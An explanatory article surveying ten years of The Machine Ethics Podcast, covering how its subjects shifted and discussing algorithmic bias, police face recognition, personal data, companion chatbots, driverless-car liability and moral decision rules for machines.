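# Bias, autonomy, work and regulation on The Machine Ethics Podcast, 2016–2026

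## The podcast and how its subjects changed from 2016 to 2026

The Machine Ethics Podcast is an interview show about artificial intelligence and its effects on society. Ben Byford, a web and games developer in Bristol, England, released the first episode on 8 March 2016 and the 119th on 1 December 2026. His guests, according to the podcast's home page, are "academics, authors, business leaders, designers and engineers". In a typical episode, he talks with one guest for forty minutes to an hour. He has also released recordings from conferences, a few compilations of answers from earlier episodes and, every winter since 2020, a review episode in which he and a guest look back over the year's AI news.

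Machine ethics, strictly, is the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. AI ethics is the wider business of deciding what people should build and how they should use it. In *2024 in review with Karin Rudolph and Ben Byford* (Byford and Rudolph, 2024), Karin Rudolph, who runs an AI ethics consultancy in Bristol, retold a case that she thought came from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Many people each send a software assistant to get them an urgent hospital appointment when there are too few to go round. Byford wondered whether the assistants could have some grasp of when to push and when to hold back, which would be machine ethics, or whether companies or the law would have to settle it. The Machine Ethics Podcast's episode list shows that some early guests proposed ways to give machines this kind of judgement. In October 2017, Susan and Michael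 Anderson discussed prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. In August 2018, Derek Leben favoured a maximin rule, under which the machine picks the action that leaves the worst-off person best off. Despite the show's name, this research takes up little of it. Only seven of the first 106 episodes are listed under "Machine Ethics" in the podcast's *Playlists*.

### Byford and his guests

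Byford came to AI from web design. SOUR's *"Machine Learning Ethics" ft. Ben Byford* (2025) reports that he worked mainly as a freelance web designer between 2009 and 2018, for clients including Virgin.com and the British Film Institute, and often had to interpret between developers and the people paying them. He also teaches data science and makes computer games, and Develop Conference's *Ben Byford*, a speaker's page for a games industry event, lists him as a director of Bristol Games Hub. In *Welcome to the Machine Ethics podcast*, Byford (2021) traced the show to his interest in AI, big data and automation in 2015. He wanted to learn from people who knew more than he did and to pass on what they told him. The About page of the Machine Ethics Podcast also expresses the hope that the show will encourage people to make technology, and decision-making algorithms in particular, "that promote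 human ideals".

He also sells advice on the subjects he asks about. In July 2018 he announced a consultancy, Ethical by Design, in the notes to an episode on evolution, and the home page credits the show to both him and the firm. Listeners give money through the membership site Patreon, and some episodes have sponsors. Airia, which sells an AI platform, sponsored Byford's *Intelligence explosion with James Barrat*, a March 2026 interview about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. There is no sign that money influenced an episode. But a host who sells ethics advice has a financial incentive to believe that companies need it, and so do some of his regular guests. One topic of Olivia Gambelin's third appearance, in December 2024, was why a company should work with an external consultant.

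Byford invites people whose work interests him, records people he meets at events, takes offers from listeners and asks guests back. Because his guests are not a representative sample, a view that many of them share may be common only among the people he likes to talk to. The audience is modest, at least on the show's own site, where most episodes from 2021 to 2026 with published transcripts have between 200 and 450 plays and downloads each.

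Byford asks almost every guest what AI is, what scares them about a future with AI and what excites them. "What is AI?" always comes first, as he told the philosopher of technology Damien Williams in *Algorithmic discrimination with Damien Williams* (Byford and Williams, 2021). Byford has made seven compilations of the answers. In the first volume on fear, from August 2021, the answers range from surveillance, faked video and climate change to the lack of women in the field and capitalism getting in the way. The definitions of AI vary as much. Williams gave the term two meanings, the automated tools already in daily use and the old dream of a conscious machine, and thought the dream was fading from view. In October 2025, the competition lawyer Giulia Trojano defined AI as a narrative written mostly by large technology companies, in *Companion AI with Giulia Trojano* (Byford and Trojano, 2025).

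### The subjects, counted

Few of the early episodes have transcripts, but the show publishes a short description of every episode. In the table below, an episode counts once towards each subject that its title or description explicitly mentions. "Discrimination" counts as bias, "privacy" as personal data, and any mention of GPT or language models as generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other material. The descriptions of episodes 1–115 come from the show's episode list, which ends there, and those of episodes 116–119 come from its home page.

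| Subject | Episodes 1–25 (2016–2018) | Episodes 26–72 (2019–2022) | Episodes 73–119 (2023–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias or fairness | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Personal data | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Jobs | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Law or regulation | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Generative AI | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Existential risk | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The environment | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The second and third periods have 47 episodes each, so their counts can be compared directly, but the first has only 25. Three of the eight episodes of 2016 are about testing, insuring or legislating for driverless cars, and no description mentions them after May 2020. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, come up once, in the review of 2021 that Byford published in January 2022. The number of descriptions that mention law has risen, but their share has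 been steadier, at a fifth in the early years, somewhat less in the middle years and a little under a quarter since 2023. The only large change is in generative AI, which rose from 4 episodes to 17.

Episode descriptions omit much of what people said, and the early ones are often a single sentence. Byford's talk with Rudolph at the end of 2024 touches on driverless cars, existential risk, fear of losing one's job and the environment, but its description mentions none of these. The count for personal data fell from seven to one partly because the vocabulary changed. Byford and Trojano discuss at length how companies mine people's chats to sell advertising, but under the headings of surveillance and advertising. The playlists on Byford's site, which group episodes by subject up to episode 106, give a partial check. The automated vehicles playlist has five episodes, the latest from August 2018,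 so that subject did drop out. The existential risk playlist has six, going back to the show's second episode, and counting words in the descriptions misses most of them. Differences of one or two are meaningless with numbers this small.

Much of the show doesn't fit any row of the table. David Gunkel and Josh Gellers discussed whether robots could have rights, and other guests talked about curating AI art, sex robots, video game characters, science fiction or computing with living neurons. Philosophy is the longest playlist, with thirty episodes.

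### Byford's account of the decade

In February 2021, Byford told Williams that the field had been "completely unknown" five years earlier. He said people first asked how automation could go wrong and for whom, and then people all over the world spent about two years writing principles, "for better or worse". He thought they were now having to apply those principles to particular systems and ask which groups each system would affect.

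The episodes follow the order he described. Jacob Turner discussed overarching principles for AI in May 2019; by February 2020 the discussion was about "going past ethical principles"; and in 2022 Byford had guests on auditing AI systems and on a public register of algorithms. It is harder to say when the field began putting principles into practice. In December 2024, nearly four years after the talk with Williams, Rudolph told Byford that the field had so far been full of theories and "hundreds of frameworks", and that they would be implemented in 2025, when the first duties under the European Union's AI Act took effect. Byford was probably describing what conscientious teams had begun to do voluntarily, and Rudolph what companies do when a law requires it.

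In *Review of 2023 with Karin Rudolph* (Byford and Rudolph, 2024), Byford called 2022 the year of generative AI and 2023 the year of existential risk. This is a fair description of public debate, but his own show covered these subjects at different times. Generative AI appears in none of the descriptions of the seven episodes he released in 2022, and the four mentions before 2023 all concern GPT-2 or GPT-3, earlier language models from OpenAI. The subject became prominent only with his review of 2022, published in February 2023, after ChatGPT had become public. Existential risk barely featured in the 2023 interviews. One of its three mentions is in the review in which he named it the theme of the year, and the other two date from March and April 2026. Byford says he cares about both existential risk and the nearer concerns of AI ethics, and sees no reason for the people working on them to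 be in conflict.

By the end of 2024 the environmental impact of AI had become his "main thing". He hoped the technology would hit "a really hard plateau" so that companies would compete on using less energy, but the plateau did not come.

### New subjects since 2023

Most of what is new on the show follows from the large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. In the 2023 review, Rudolph explained that the software finds patterns in a vast body of data and predicts what comes next. In *2025 wrap up with Lisa Talia Moretti & Ben Byford* (Byford and Moretti, 2026), Byford described how such a model becomes a chatbot. After the training on text, the company trains the model again on how well it answers questions, drawing on years of people's chats. The result is very good at being something people like to talk to. Older chatbots, as he had reminded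 Trojano, used a store of knowledge and some rules for interpreting a sentence, and few people would have mistaken one for a friend. Prediction also explains a familiar fault in these models, which is that they nearly always give an answer, and the most likely answer may be wrong.

Lisa Talia Moretti, a digital sociologist, wants people to stop saying that such systems think or reason, because the words lead people to misplace their trust. In Byford's rough explanation, the newer "reasoning" models feed their first output back in with the original task and check it, several times if needed. Moretti calls that pattern matching and statistical probability. Her objection is to the word and doesn't address how well the procedure solves problems. Byford thought the procedure was extremely useful for certain tasks.

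The two of them began that review, recorded in January 2026, with "AI slop", low-quality generated content that nobody has bothered to correct. Moretti said that office managers tell staff to use the tools without training them, and a colleague then spends an hour or two repairing the result. Moretti mentioned research on the lost time but didn't say whose it was. Byford first discussed social media, where he expected slop and adverts to crowd out everything else, and half-jokingly predicted "the end of social media". He also feared that models would end up being trained on their own output.

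He also gets "quite a lot of emails" from listeners who believe they have found a sentient being in a chatbot. He does not believe them, but admits he has no test to offer them, since nobody has settled what would count as sentience or how to measure it. He gave no number, and people who write to a podcast about machine ethics are not typical chatbot users. Still, Moretti had just described people who had breakdowns after long exchanges with a chatbot they thought understood them, and an episode in November 2025 had already included "AI psychosis" among its topics.

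Some companies sell that impression of being understood. Trojano distinguishes companion chatbots from general ones by their function of standing in for a friend, a lover or someone who has died, though she grants that people also become attached to general ones. Her main case is Replika, an app whose marketing promised a soulmate. Its terms let the company alter the companion and gave users no real ownership of their conversations with it. Italy's data protection regulator investigated because children could access the app. Replika, which had drawn users towards erotic role-play, then removed it, and some users said their companion had been "lobotomized" and moved to more explicit services. Trojano still would not ban companions. A person who cannot leave the house may find real comfort in one, and she knew of no long-term study that compared such comfort with the harm. She proposed, as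 what she called a provocation, that users should be able to download their companion and keep it. This would protect them from later changes by the company but would not address dependence. Her purpose was mostly to make the companies admit how much they gain from keeping control.

Byford worried most about advertising. A search page shows many results, some of them marked as paid for, whereas a chatbot gives one answer, in a voice the user may have grown fond of, and could influence opinions as easily as purchases. This was a forecast, but Trojano pointed to early steps in that direction. Meta had just said that from December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise adverts, except in Britain, the EU and South Korea, and OpenAI had made deals that let people buy goods from inside ChatGPT.

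Talk of an AI bubble reflects doubt about whether such income can ever repay what investors have spent. The bubble has been a main topic twice, with the entrepreneur Tim El-Sheikh in November 2025 and with David Gerard, in an episode called *AI Delusion*, in October 2026. AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2025) carried a summary of the El-Sheikh episode, whose topics included "snake oil salesmen" and "why we need all these data centres". Byford said the building of data centres looked like "a colossal waste of time and energy". Moretti criticised circular investment, in which chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers put money into one another, as well as spending on lobbying and on buying up competitors. She offered no figures. Circular investment is a reason for suspicion, but a company can finance its own customers and still be right about demand. It would be right if revenue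 from outside the circle caught up with the spending, but neither Byford nor Moretti discussed revenue.

Data centres also link the bubble to Byford's concern for the environment. Climate had come up before, for example in a February 2019 talk on the technology industry, and the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Pages tagged* index lists five items under climate change. Only the hundredth episode, *DeepDive* (Byford, Smith and colleagues, 2025), is wholly about it. Byford had long wanted to make the episode, and he interviewed four people for it: Hannah Smith of the Green Web Foundation, Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce, Will Alpine, who had left Microsoft to campaign against oil companies' use of AI, and the media scholar Mél Hogan.

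They agreed that the largest models use far more computing power than most tasks need, but disagreed on nearly everything else. Smith was concerned about the use of energy, scarce raw materials and water. Chip factories need very pure water, and data centres use water for cooling, sometimes in places short of it. She said that making the equipment takes at least as much energy as running it. Gamazaychikov cited a Google study of its own AI chips in which manufacturing accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of carbon emissions. Google's figure is the better evidence on carbon, though it covers only one company's hardware and leaves out water and minerals, as Gamazaychikov conceded. Alpine thought both were focusing on the wrong problem. He said the larger harm is indirect, because AI helps oil and gas companies process seismic data and find more to extract. According to him, the added emissions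 from a few such deals were many times Microsoft's own operational footprint. He had worked on the platforms involved, which gives the claim some weight, but he did not show the calculation.

Smith said there was no evidence whatsoever that AI can help the climate, then allowed that it might do 5 or 10 per cent of the job in expert hands. Alpine drew a more useful distinction between analytical systems, which are small and accurate and already help to balance electricity grids, and generative systems, which account for the heavy consumption. The success of analytical systems therefore doesn't excuse the consumption of generative ones. Gamazaychikov was helping to launch a public energy rating for models so that buyers could compare them. Smith asked developers to publish their figures and choose greener hosting, while Alpine wanted policy above all. Hogan would have advised a company to certify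 itself free of AI and advertise the fact.

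## Biased systems and personal data

Algorithmic bias is a system's tendency to treat some groups worse than others. It came up on the podcast as early as June 2016, when Lydia Nicholas discussed "managing data bias," according to the episode list. Guests since then have differed mainly over the remedy. Some would correct the data and measure the results, while others would change who takes part in building the system. Damien Williams thinks some systems should not be used until the institutions that want them have changed.

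### Correcting the data

To correct a biased system, developers look for people whom the training data leave out or misdescribe, add examples of them, and then compare the system's mistakes across groups. They need a measure of fairness for the comparison, and different measures can conflict. In July 2022, Reid Blackman, author of a book on managing the ethical risks of AI, discussed how to weigh them. Neither his episode nor Nicholas's has a transcript, but invented figures show how the measures can conflict.

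Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 50 people in one group would repay but only 20 in the other. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly and lent only to those who would repay, it would approve the first group two and a half times as often as the second. If it instead approved 35 people from each group, it would have to refuse 15 who would have repaid and lend to 15 who would default. Better data would not determine which outcome is fairer, so somebody has to decide, and Blackman also discussed ethics committees.

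### Changing who takes part

In *Diversity in the AI life-cycle with Caitlin Kraft-Buchman* (Byford and Kraft-Buchman, 2024), Kraft-Buchman, who runs the Geneva feminist organisation Women at the Table, objected to developers who choose one of about 21 fairness metrics and then force everything to fit it. She would start with the objective and the team, assess the effect on human rights before building anything, and check the objective again when choosing data, choosing a model and deploying it.

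Kraft-Buchman's main example was an American hospital system that ordered the queue in an emergency room. Its designers used the number of times a person had seen a doctor in the past year to judge how ill that person was. People without health insurance seldom see a doctor and go straight to the emergency room, so the system sent poor patients and people of colour to the back. She argued that the system would have been fairer if intake nurses and people from the waiting room had helped to design it. She calls their knowledge "lived experience expertise" and values it as highly as technical expertise. She said that hiring more women would not be enough, because not all women are experts on gender or care about the social good.

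*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, documents a similar case. The algorithm chose American patients for extra care, using past medical spending as a proxy for need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers found the fault by auditing records, and most of the bias disappeared when they changed what the algorithm predicted. Outsiders with access to the data can evidently repair a bad proxy without involving patients. But the researchers found this one after the system was in use, and Kraft-Buchman wants to catch such errors beforehand.

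Byford doubted the first step, because a company whose real aim is to trick people into buying things could go through the whole process unsupervised. Kraft-Buchman replied that no company would write such an aim down. If made to state one, it would say that it wanted, for example, to deliver pizza quickly, and it might then notice that it was also collecting private data. This is a weak safeguard against a company willing to state one aim and pursue another. Her method is more likely to work with a willing public body. The canton of Geneva had asked her organisation how to find people who were not receiving services they were entitled to. In her view, officials more often ask whom they can exclude.

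Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, two Cambridge researchers, question whether correction makes sense at all. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), which McInerney published under the name Mackereth, they examined hiring tools whose sellers promise to remove race and gender from the assessment of candidates. They argued that a tool cannot delete race and gender as if they were separate attributes, because both affect how people judge everything else about a candidate. Their conversation with Byford covered whether good technology is possible and what feminism, Aboriginal studies and mixed-race studies could offer developers, according to AIhub's *Good tech with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney* (2024). They discussed who counts as a designer in *The Role of Designers in AI Ethics with Tomasz Hollanek*, an episode of their own podcast, The Good Robot.

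Common Voice is an example of large-scale participation in speech recognition. Volunteers contribute recordings so that software can learn their languages, and Mozilla puts the collection at more than 300 languages and 750,000 contributors. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who used to direct it, now runs the Mozilla Data Collective, where communities set the terms on which others may use their data. In its account of good practice in the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, the Collective contrasts this approach with models such as OpenAI's Whisper, which learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, probably without the speakers' consent. Software that understands a small language can help its speakers, but it can also help a government eavesdrop on them. *Data Collective with E.M. Lewis-Jong* (Byford and Lewis-Jong, 2026) has no transcript, but its listed topics include under-represented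 cultures and "negative uses of datasets".

### Williams on systems that better data cannot fix

Williams, a doctoral student at Virginia Tech when he talked to Byford in February 2021, began with designers' expectations about what a normal body or a normal life is like, which they often hold without noticing. These expectations determine which people they sample and what they treat as the average. Anyone they failed to think of becomes an anomaly, and the staff who operate the system learn to treat anomalies with suspicion.

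Williams's clearest example was airport body scanners. An officer presses a button for the sex the traveller appears to be, and the machine flags whatever does not fit. Transgender travellers therefore get extra searches. So do people with an ostomy bag, which collects waste after bowel or bladder surgery and sits at the hip, where someone might carry a weapon. He said that rough searches had several times emptied a bag onto its wearer.

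His next case was disability benefits, which many American states and localities calculate by algorithm. Some recipients' payments fell sharply from one year to the next although their condition had not changed, and they could not find out why because the authorities kept the algorithms' workings hidden. The American Civil Liberties Union had to sue to see those workings. Byford found it hard to believe that anyone would install such a system and tell people there was nothing to be done.

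Both of these systems seem fixable. A scanner could be trained to identify ostomy bags, and a state could publish its formula and hear appeals. Police face recognition is different, according to Williams, because it would do harm even if it identified faces accurately. Cameras have long captured darker skin badly, and more varied training data would help. The police would then have a camera that "sees my face better", as he put it, but would still point it most often at people who look like him. Officers find crime where they look for it, and they take each discovery as confirmation that they were right to look there. Software that kept learning from its own use would pick up the same pattern.

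Byford asked whether face recognition would be a good idea if the data represented everyone and American policing were less biased. Williams said it might then be usable without vast harm to justice, but the country would first have to confront and repair centuries of treating Black people and immigrants as criminals by nature. He rejected Amazon's plan, then in the news, to keep working with the police to see whether they abused the technology, because the communities concerned had been reporting abuse for ten years.

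An invented example separates the two questions. Suppose a system wrongly matches 1 face in 1,000 in each of two groups. If the police scan 10,000 people from the first group and 40,000 from the second, they get 10 false matches in the first and 40 in the second. The system is equally accurate for both groups, but if the groups are the same size, a member of the second is four times as likely to be wrongly matched. If the system made a tenth as many errors, the false matches would fall to 1 and 4. The ratio would stay the same, but there would be 45 fewer false matches, most of them in the group that the police scan more. Better accuracy is therefore worth having even where it can't make the risk equal.

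It does nothing about correct matches. Even if both groups break the law at the same rate, the police will catch four times as many offenders in the group they scan four times as much, and the arrests will seem to justify the next deployment. This part of Williams's argument is sound, but it applies equally to patrols and stop and search. He did not explain why face recognition should wait for a reformed police force when those practices do not. Scale might be a reason, since one camera can check thousands of people an hour. He also left out the benefits, which include the arrest of people who have harmed others in the same communities.

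### Face recognition in British policing

British police use face recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, they compare a picture, such as a still from a security camera, with custody photographs on the Police National Database. Live systems scan passers-by and alert officers to anyone who resembles a person on a watchlist.

The software used for retrospective searches has not yet been fully corrected. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, of the algorithm then in use. The testers searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software still offered a match. At a low match threshold, it did so in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men.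 An officer has to check each suggested match before anyone acts on it, which limits the damage. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

The police's handling of the old algorithm supports Williams. The Guardian reported in the same month that police chiefs had learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the match threshold, which reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible lead then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change, giving up a partial technical remedy because it produced fewer leads.

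Live systems make far fewer mistakes. In its 2025 annual report on live facial recognition, London's Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts and 962 arrests in a year, from more than three million faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, compared with about 13 per cent of London's residents. Ten cases are too few to show much about the algorithm. The force also deletes the biometric data of people who do not match, so it cannot say how many of the three million were Black. The excess might come from the software or from where the police use it. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, calculated that more than half of the live deployments in 2024 were in areas where the Black share of the population was above the London average. The police say they go where crime is high, which is a proper reason if the crime figures are sound, but the reasoning is circular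 if those figures partly reflect where officers have looked before.

Police facial recognition in London gives about one false alert in 300,000 faces, and this accuracy has removed most of the harm from mistaken identity on the city's streets. Testing the software cannot settle the remaining dispute, which is about whom the police choose to look for and where.

### Consent, deletion or an end to the trade

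Measuring bias requires recording who people are, as the missing figure for Black passers-by shows. Kraft-Buchman wants much more data about women's health because medicine has so little, but guests who talk about privacy mostly want organisations to know less about people.

Personal data is information about an identifiable person. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using this data. It also lets people demand a copy of their data and, in many cases, its deletion. Byford discussed the law with the digital rights campaigner Ruth Coustick-Deal a month before it took effect. *Digital rights with Ruth Coustick-Deal* (Byford, 2018) has no transcript, but the biography published with it describes her as an advocate of "a consent-focused approach to technology".

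Byford used the new rights to get his file from Facebook and was astonished by its size. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, had done the same and suspected that Facebook had withheld what it had inferred about her. She still advises people to make such requests, because ignored requests leave a paper trail for the regulator.

Consent itself has drawn heavier criticism. *A feminist Critique to digital consent* argues that it serves mainly to legalise the advertising industry's trade in people's behaviour. Varon and Peña (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and consent*, similarly argue that officials running digital anti-poverty programmes use individual consent to legitimise data collection. The objection is strong there because a person who needs the money is hardly free to refuse, and it would also apply to Williams's benefit claimants.

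Miranda Mowbray, who lectures on cyber security and the ethics of big data at the University of Bristol, put the duty on the people who hold the data. The topics of *Respecting data with Miranda Mowbray* (Byford, 2018) include "not collecting data you don't need and deleting things", and sitting down as a team to discuss the ethics of a project. The GDPR already contains a version of the rule against collecting unneeded data, but organisations decide, at least at first, what they need. Accelerating AI Ethics' *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?* presents the view of Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone that the law should concentrate more on how organisations use data than on what they collect. Véliz gave an example that supports his view. People wouldn't think of withholding the way they swipe a phone, but a company might guess from it that someone will develop Parkinson's disease,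 and refuse that person a job.

Her best-known example supports Mowbray's position. In *Privacy and the end of the data economy with Carissa Veliz* (Byford and Véliz, 2020), she compared the Netherlands and France under Nazi occupation. The Netherlands had kept detailed registers of its people, while France had decided in 1872 not to record religion. The Nazis found and killed about 73 per cent of Jews in the Netherlands and 25 per cent in France. In 1943 a Dutch resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry, and sympathetic firemen came late and used more water than they needed, but only about 15 per cent of the records were destroyed. The two occupations differed in many other ways, so the registers can't account for the whole gap. But the example does show that rules about how data may be used protect people only while whoever holds the data obeys them.

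Véliz compares personal data to asbestos, which is cheap, useful and poisonous. She said personal data exposes individuals to identity theft and discrimination, and the companies that hold it to leaks and fines. She cited a £183 million fine on British Airways for a breach, but the regulator had only proposed that sum, and it settled on £20 million in the month they recorded the episode. She said society suffers as well, because people see different prices and different news. Oxford Martin School's *We need to stop the data economy* carries her call for "a complete ban on personal data trades". She also told Byford she wanted a ban on personalised content and a fiduciary duty, the kind a doctor or lawyer owes, to use people's data only for their benefit. She needs these additions because a ban on selling data would not affect a company that only sells advertisers access to the people it has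 profiled.

Byford agreed with nearly all of this and said he almost had to play devil's advocate. His one real disagreement came after the interview, when he told listeners that her book was unfair to suggest that technology companies might be neglecting security on purpose. He said he had worked on such teams and they tried their best. During the interview, he asked whether machine learning could do without so much data. Véliz answered that most useful data are not personal, and that AlphaGo Zero had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. She also expected better algorithms to need less data, but large language models have since needed more.

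She also described differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can be sure of any one person's data. For example, a pollster asks people whether they voted yes and tells each of them to toss a coin in secret. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they toss again, and tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. Three quarters of the answers are true. If *p* is the real share of yes voters, the share who say yes is 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), or 0.25 + 0.5*p*. When 45 per cent say yes, the real figure is about 40 per cent. No single answer proves how someone voted, though in this case a yes is true two times in three. The pollster needs about four times as many people for the same precision. The method works for totals and averages, but not for a chatbot that has to remember what one person told it.

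### Children's chats and the sale of Character.AI

Chatbots collect more intimate material than a poll can, and attempts to make them safe for children may add to it. When Giulia Trojano spoke to Byford in October 2025, OpenAI had just introduced parental controls on ChatGPT, after a lawsuit over the death of a boy who had told it of his suicidal thoughts. Trojano relayed a warning from privacy advocates that a company that checks conversations for danger has to monitor them more closely, and can then mine what it sees. Byford's instinct was not to keep the data at all, but he admitted that a company might then be unable to verify what a safety law requires. Trojano mentioned encrypted checks that confirm a person's age without revealing their identity. These would address the concern about identity documents, but not the concern about monitoring what children write.

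She also asked what happens to users when the company behind a companion chatbot goes bust. A year later, on 12 October 2026, Character.AI, a companion service once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Forty-two US state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million. The company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, states that the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

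Trojano had feared that people would lose their companions, but in this case the companions survive and a new owner gets the conversations. Whatever users agreed to at sign-up, they could not have known who would be reading their chats in 2027 or what that owner would want from them. Trojano suggested that people should be able to download a companion, which would give them a copy but leave the original with the buyer. Deletion before the sale would have protected them better. Véliz's ban might not have stopped the transfer, because the data went along with a working business, but the fiduciary duty she proposes would have bound the new owner as well as the old one. The exception for minors is the strongest protection in the deal, though it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. The buyer would presumably also get the chats of a fourteen-year-old who claimed to be twenty, unless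 the company had done the kind of age check that worries privacy advocates. The sale still needed a court's approval when the company announced it.

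## Handing decisions and jobs to machines

Byford's first guest, in March 2016, was Nick Reed of TRL, a British transport research laboratory that was testing driverless cars. These cars can drive themselves for all or part of a journey. Byford's guests have disagreed about who should answer for the decision when a driverless car hurts someone, and about whether people should mind when machines take over their work.

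### Who answers for a driverless car

The podcast's three 2016 episodes on driverless cars have no transcripts, but its episode list shows that they approached responsibility through testing, liability and insurance. Reed discussed how Britain was testing the cars. Lucy McCormick, a barrister, covered crashes involving Google and Tesla cars and the insurance law then being prepared. Matthew Channon, a specialist in insurance law, discussed a central government fund and strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. McCormick and Channon later wrote the textbook *The Law and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) with Kyriaki Noussia.

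British law has mostly taken this route. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to accept responsibility for how a car drives before the car may drive itself. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control, but must take over when it asks. The government can fine the company, and the company commits a crime if it gives false information about safety. The cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

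Some driverless cars probably meet that standard already. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 127 million miles, up to September 2025. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so that distance is too short to compare deaths reliably.

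In *Probability & moral responsibility with Olivia Gambelin* (Byford and Gambelin, 2020), Gambelin, who runs an ethics consultancy, argued that as self-driving cars improve, each remaining crash attracts more blame. She wrote her master's thesis against a claim she often heard from engineers, that crashes would become so rare that nobody would need to settle who was to blame. She explained that people blame an offender with a long record and a hard childhood less than one with a clean record who acted out of boredom, because they expected better of the second. In the same way, they forgive a car that is still in development but not one that is supposed to be nearly perfect.

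Even if she is right that people would blame a company more for each crash, she may be wrong about the total blame. If crashes fell by 90 per cent and people blamed the company three times as much for each remaining one, total blame would fall by 70 per cent. Her comparison also concerns what people expect, which is an imperfect guide to how much blame a company deserves. However rare crashes become, a company deserves less blame for a fault that no reasonable test would have found than for an obvious one.

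One case does suggest that a single crash can help end a company's plans. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. But the state also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, so the crash alone doesn't explain the reaction. Byford wondered at what point the lives saved would outweigh the public's sense of injustice. The 2024 Act can't settle that question, but it establishes in advance who is responsible if someone is hurt, as Gambelin wanted.

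### Building moral rules into the machine

Derek Leben, a philosopher, wanted the car itself to follow a moral rule. His August 2018 episode has no transcript, but he set out the rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It comes from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society without knowing their own place in it. Leben thinks they would choose maximin. Under this rule, the car estimates everyone's chance of survival for each possible action and finds the lowest. It then takes the action whose lowest chance is highest.

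Suppose a car with one passenger is about to hit one pedestrian. The chances of survival below are invented.

| Action | Passenger | Pedestrian | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| Swerve | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

A car following maximin would swerve, because the lowest chance of survival would then be 0.60 instead of 0.40. A car that maximised the total of the two chances would go straight. The pedestrian can object that going straight leaves them a 0.40 chance when both people could have had 0.60. The passenger can object that swerving raises their risk of death from 1 to 40 per cent, and few people would buy a car that did this.

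Rawls's thought experiment doesn't clearly support Leben here. Someone who was equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian would have a 0.695 chance of surviving if the car went straight and only 0.60 if it swerved. They would choose maximin only if they refused to use those odds or cared about much more than their chance of survival. Maximin does worse with more people. If one action gave one person a 0.40 chance of surviving and ten others 0.99, and another gave all eleven 0.41, maximin would choose the second, raising expected deaths from 0.7 to about 6.5.

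Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, objects to treating machines as decision-makers. Her March 2017 episode, *AI as slaves*, has no transcript, but in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) she argued that people are responsible for what robots do because they design and own them, and that treating a robot as a moral being would let its makers and owners escape that responsibility. In July 2022 Reid Blackman discussed machine ethics as a "fools errand", according to the episode list, which doesn't give his reasons.

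Bryson's position is compatible with a car that runs Leben's rule, as long as the company is held responsible for choosing that rule. The 2024 Act works in roughly this way. It sets a standard for driving and makes a company responsible, but it doesn't specify whom the car should save.

The podcast has covered autonomous weapons very little, although they routinely select whom to kill. Byford and Merve Hickok discussed them in the review of 2021, which has no transcript. Government experts have discussed such weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2017, and their latest mandate was to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026. The experts decide by consensus, and Russia and the United States have opposed a binding treaty.

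### AI agents

AI agents again raised the question of who decides. These systems carry out tasks by taking a series of actions themselves, and most use a large language model. Byford and Rudolph described one design in which an "orchestrator" receives a request, such as booking a hotel, and divides the work among several other agents. One might make a plan and another check it.

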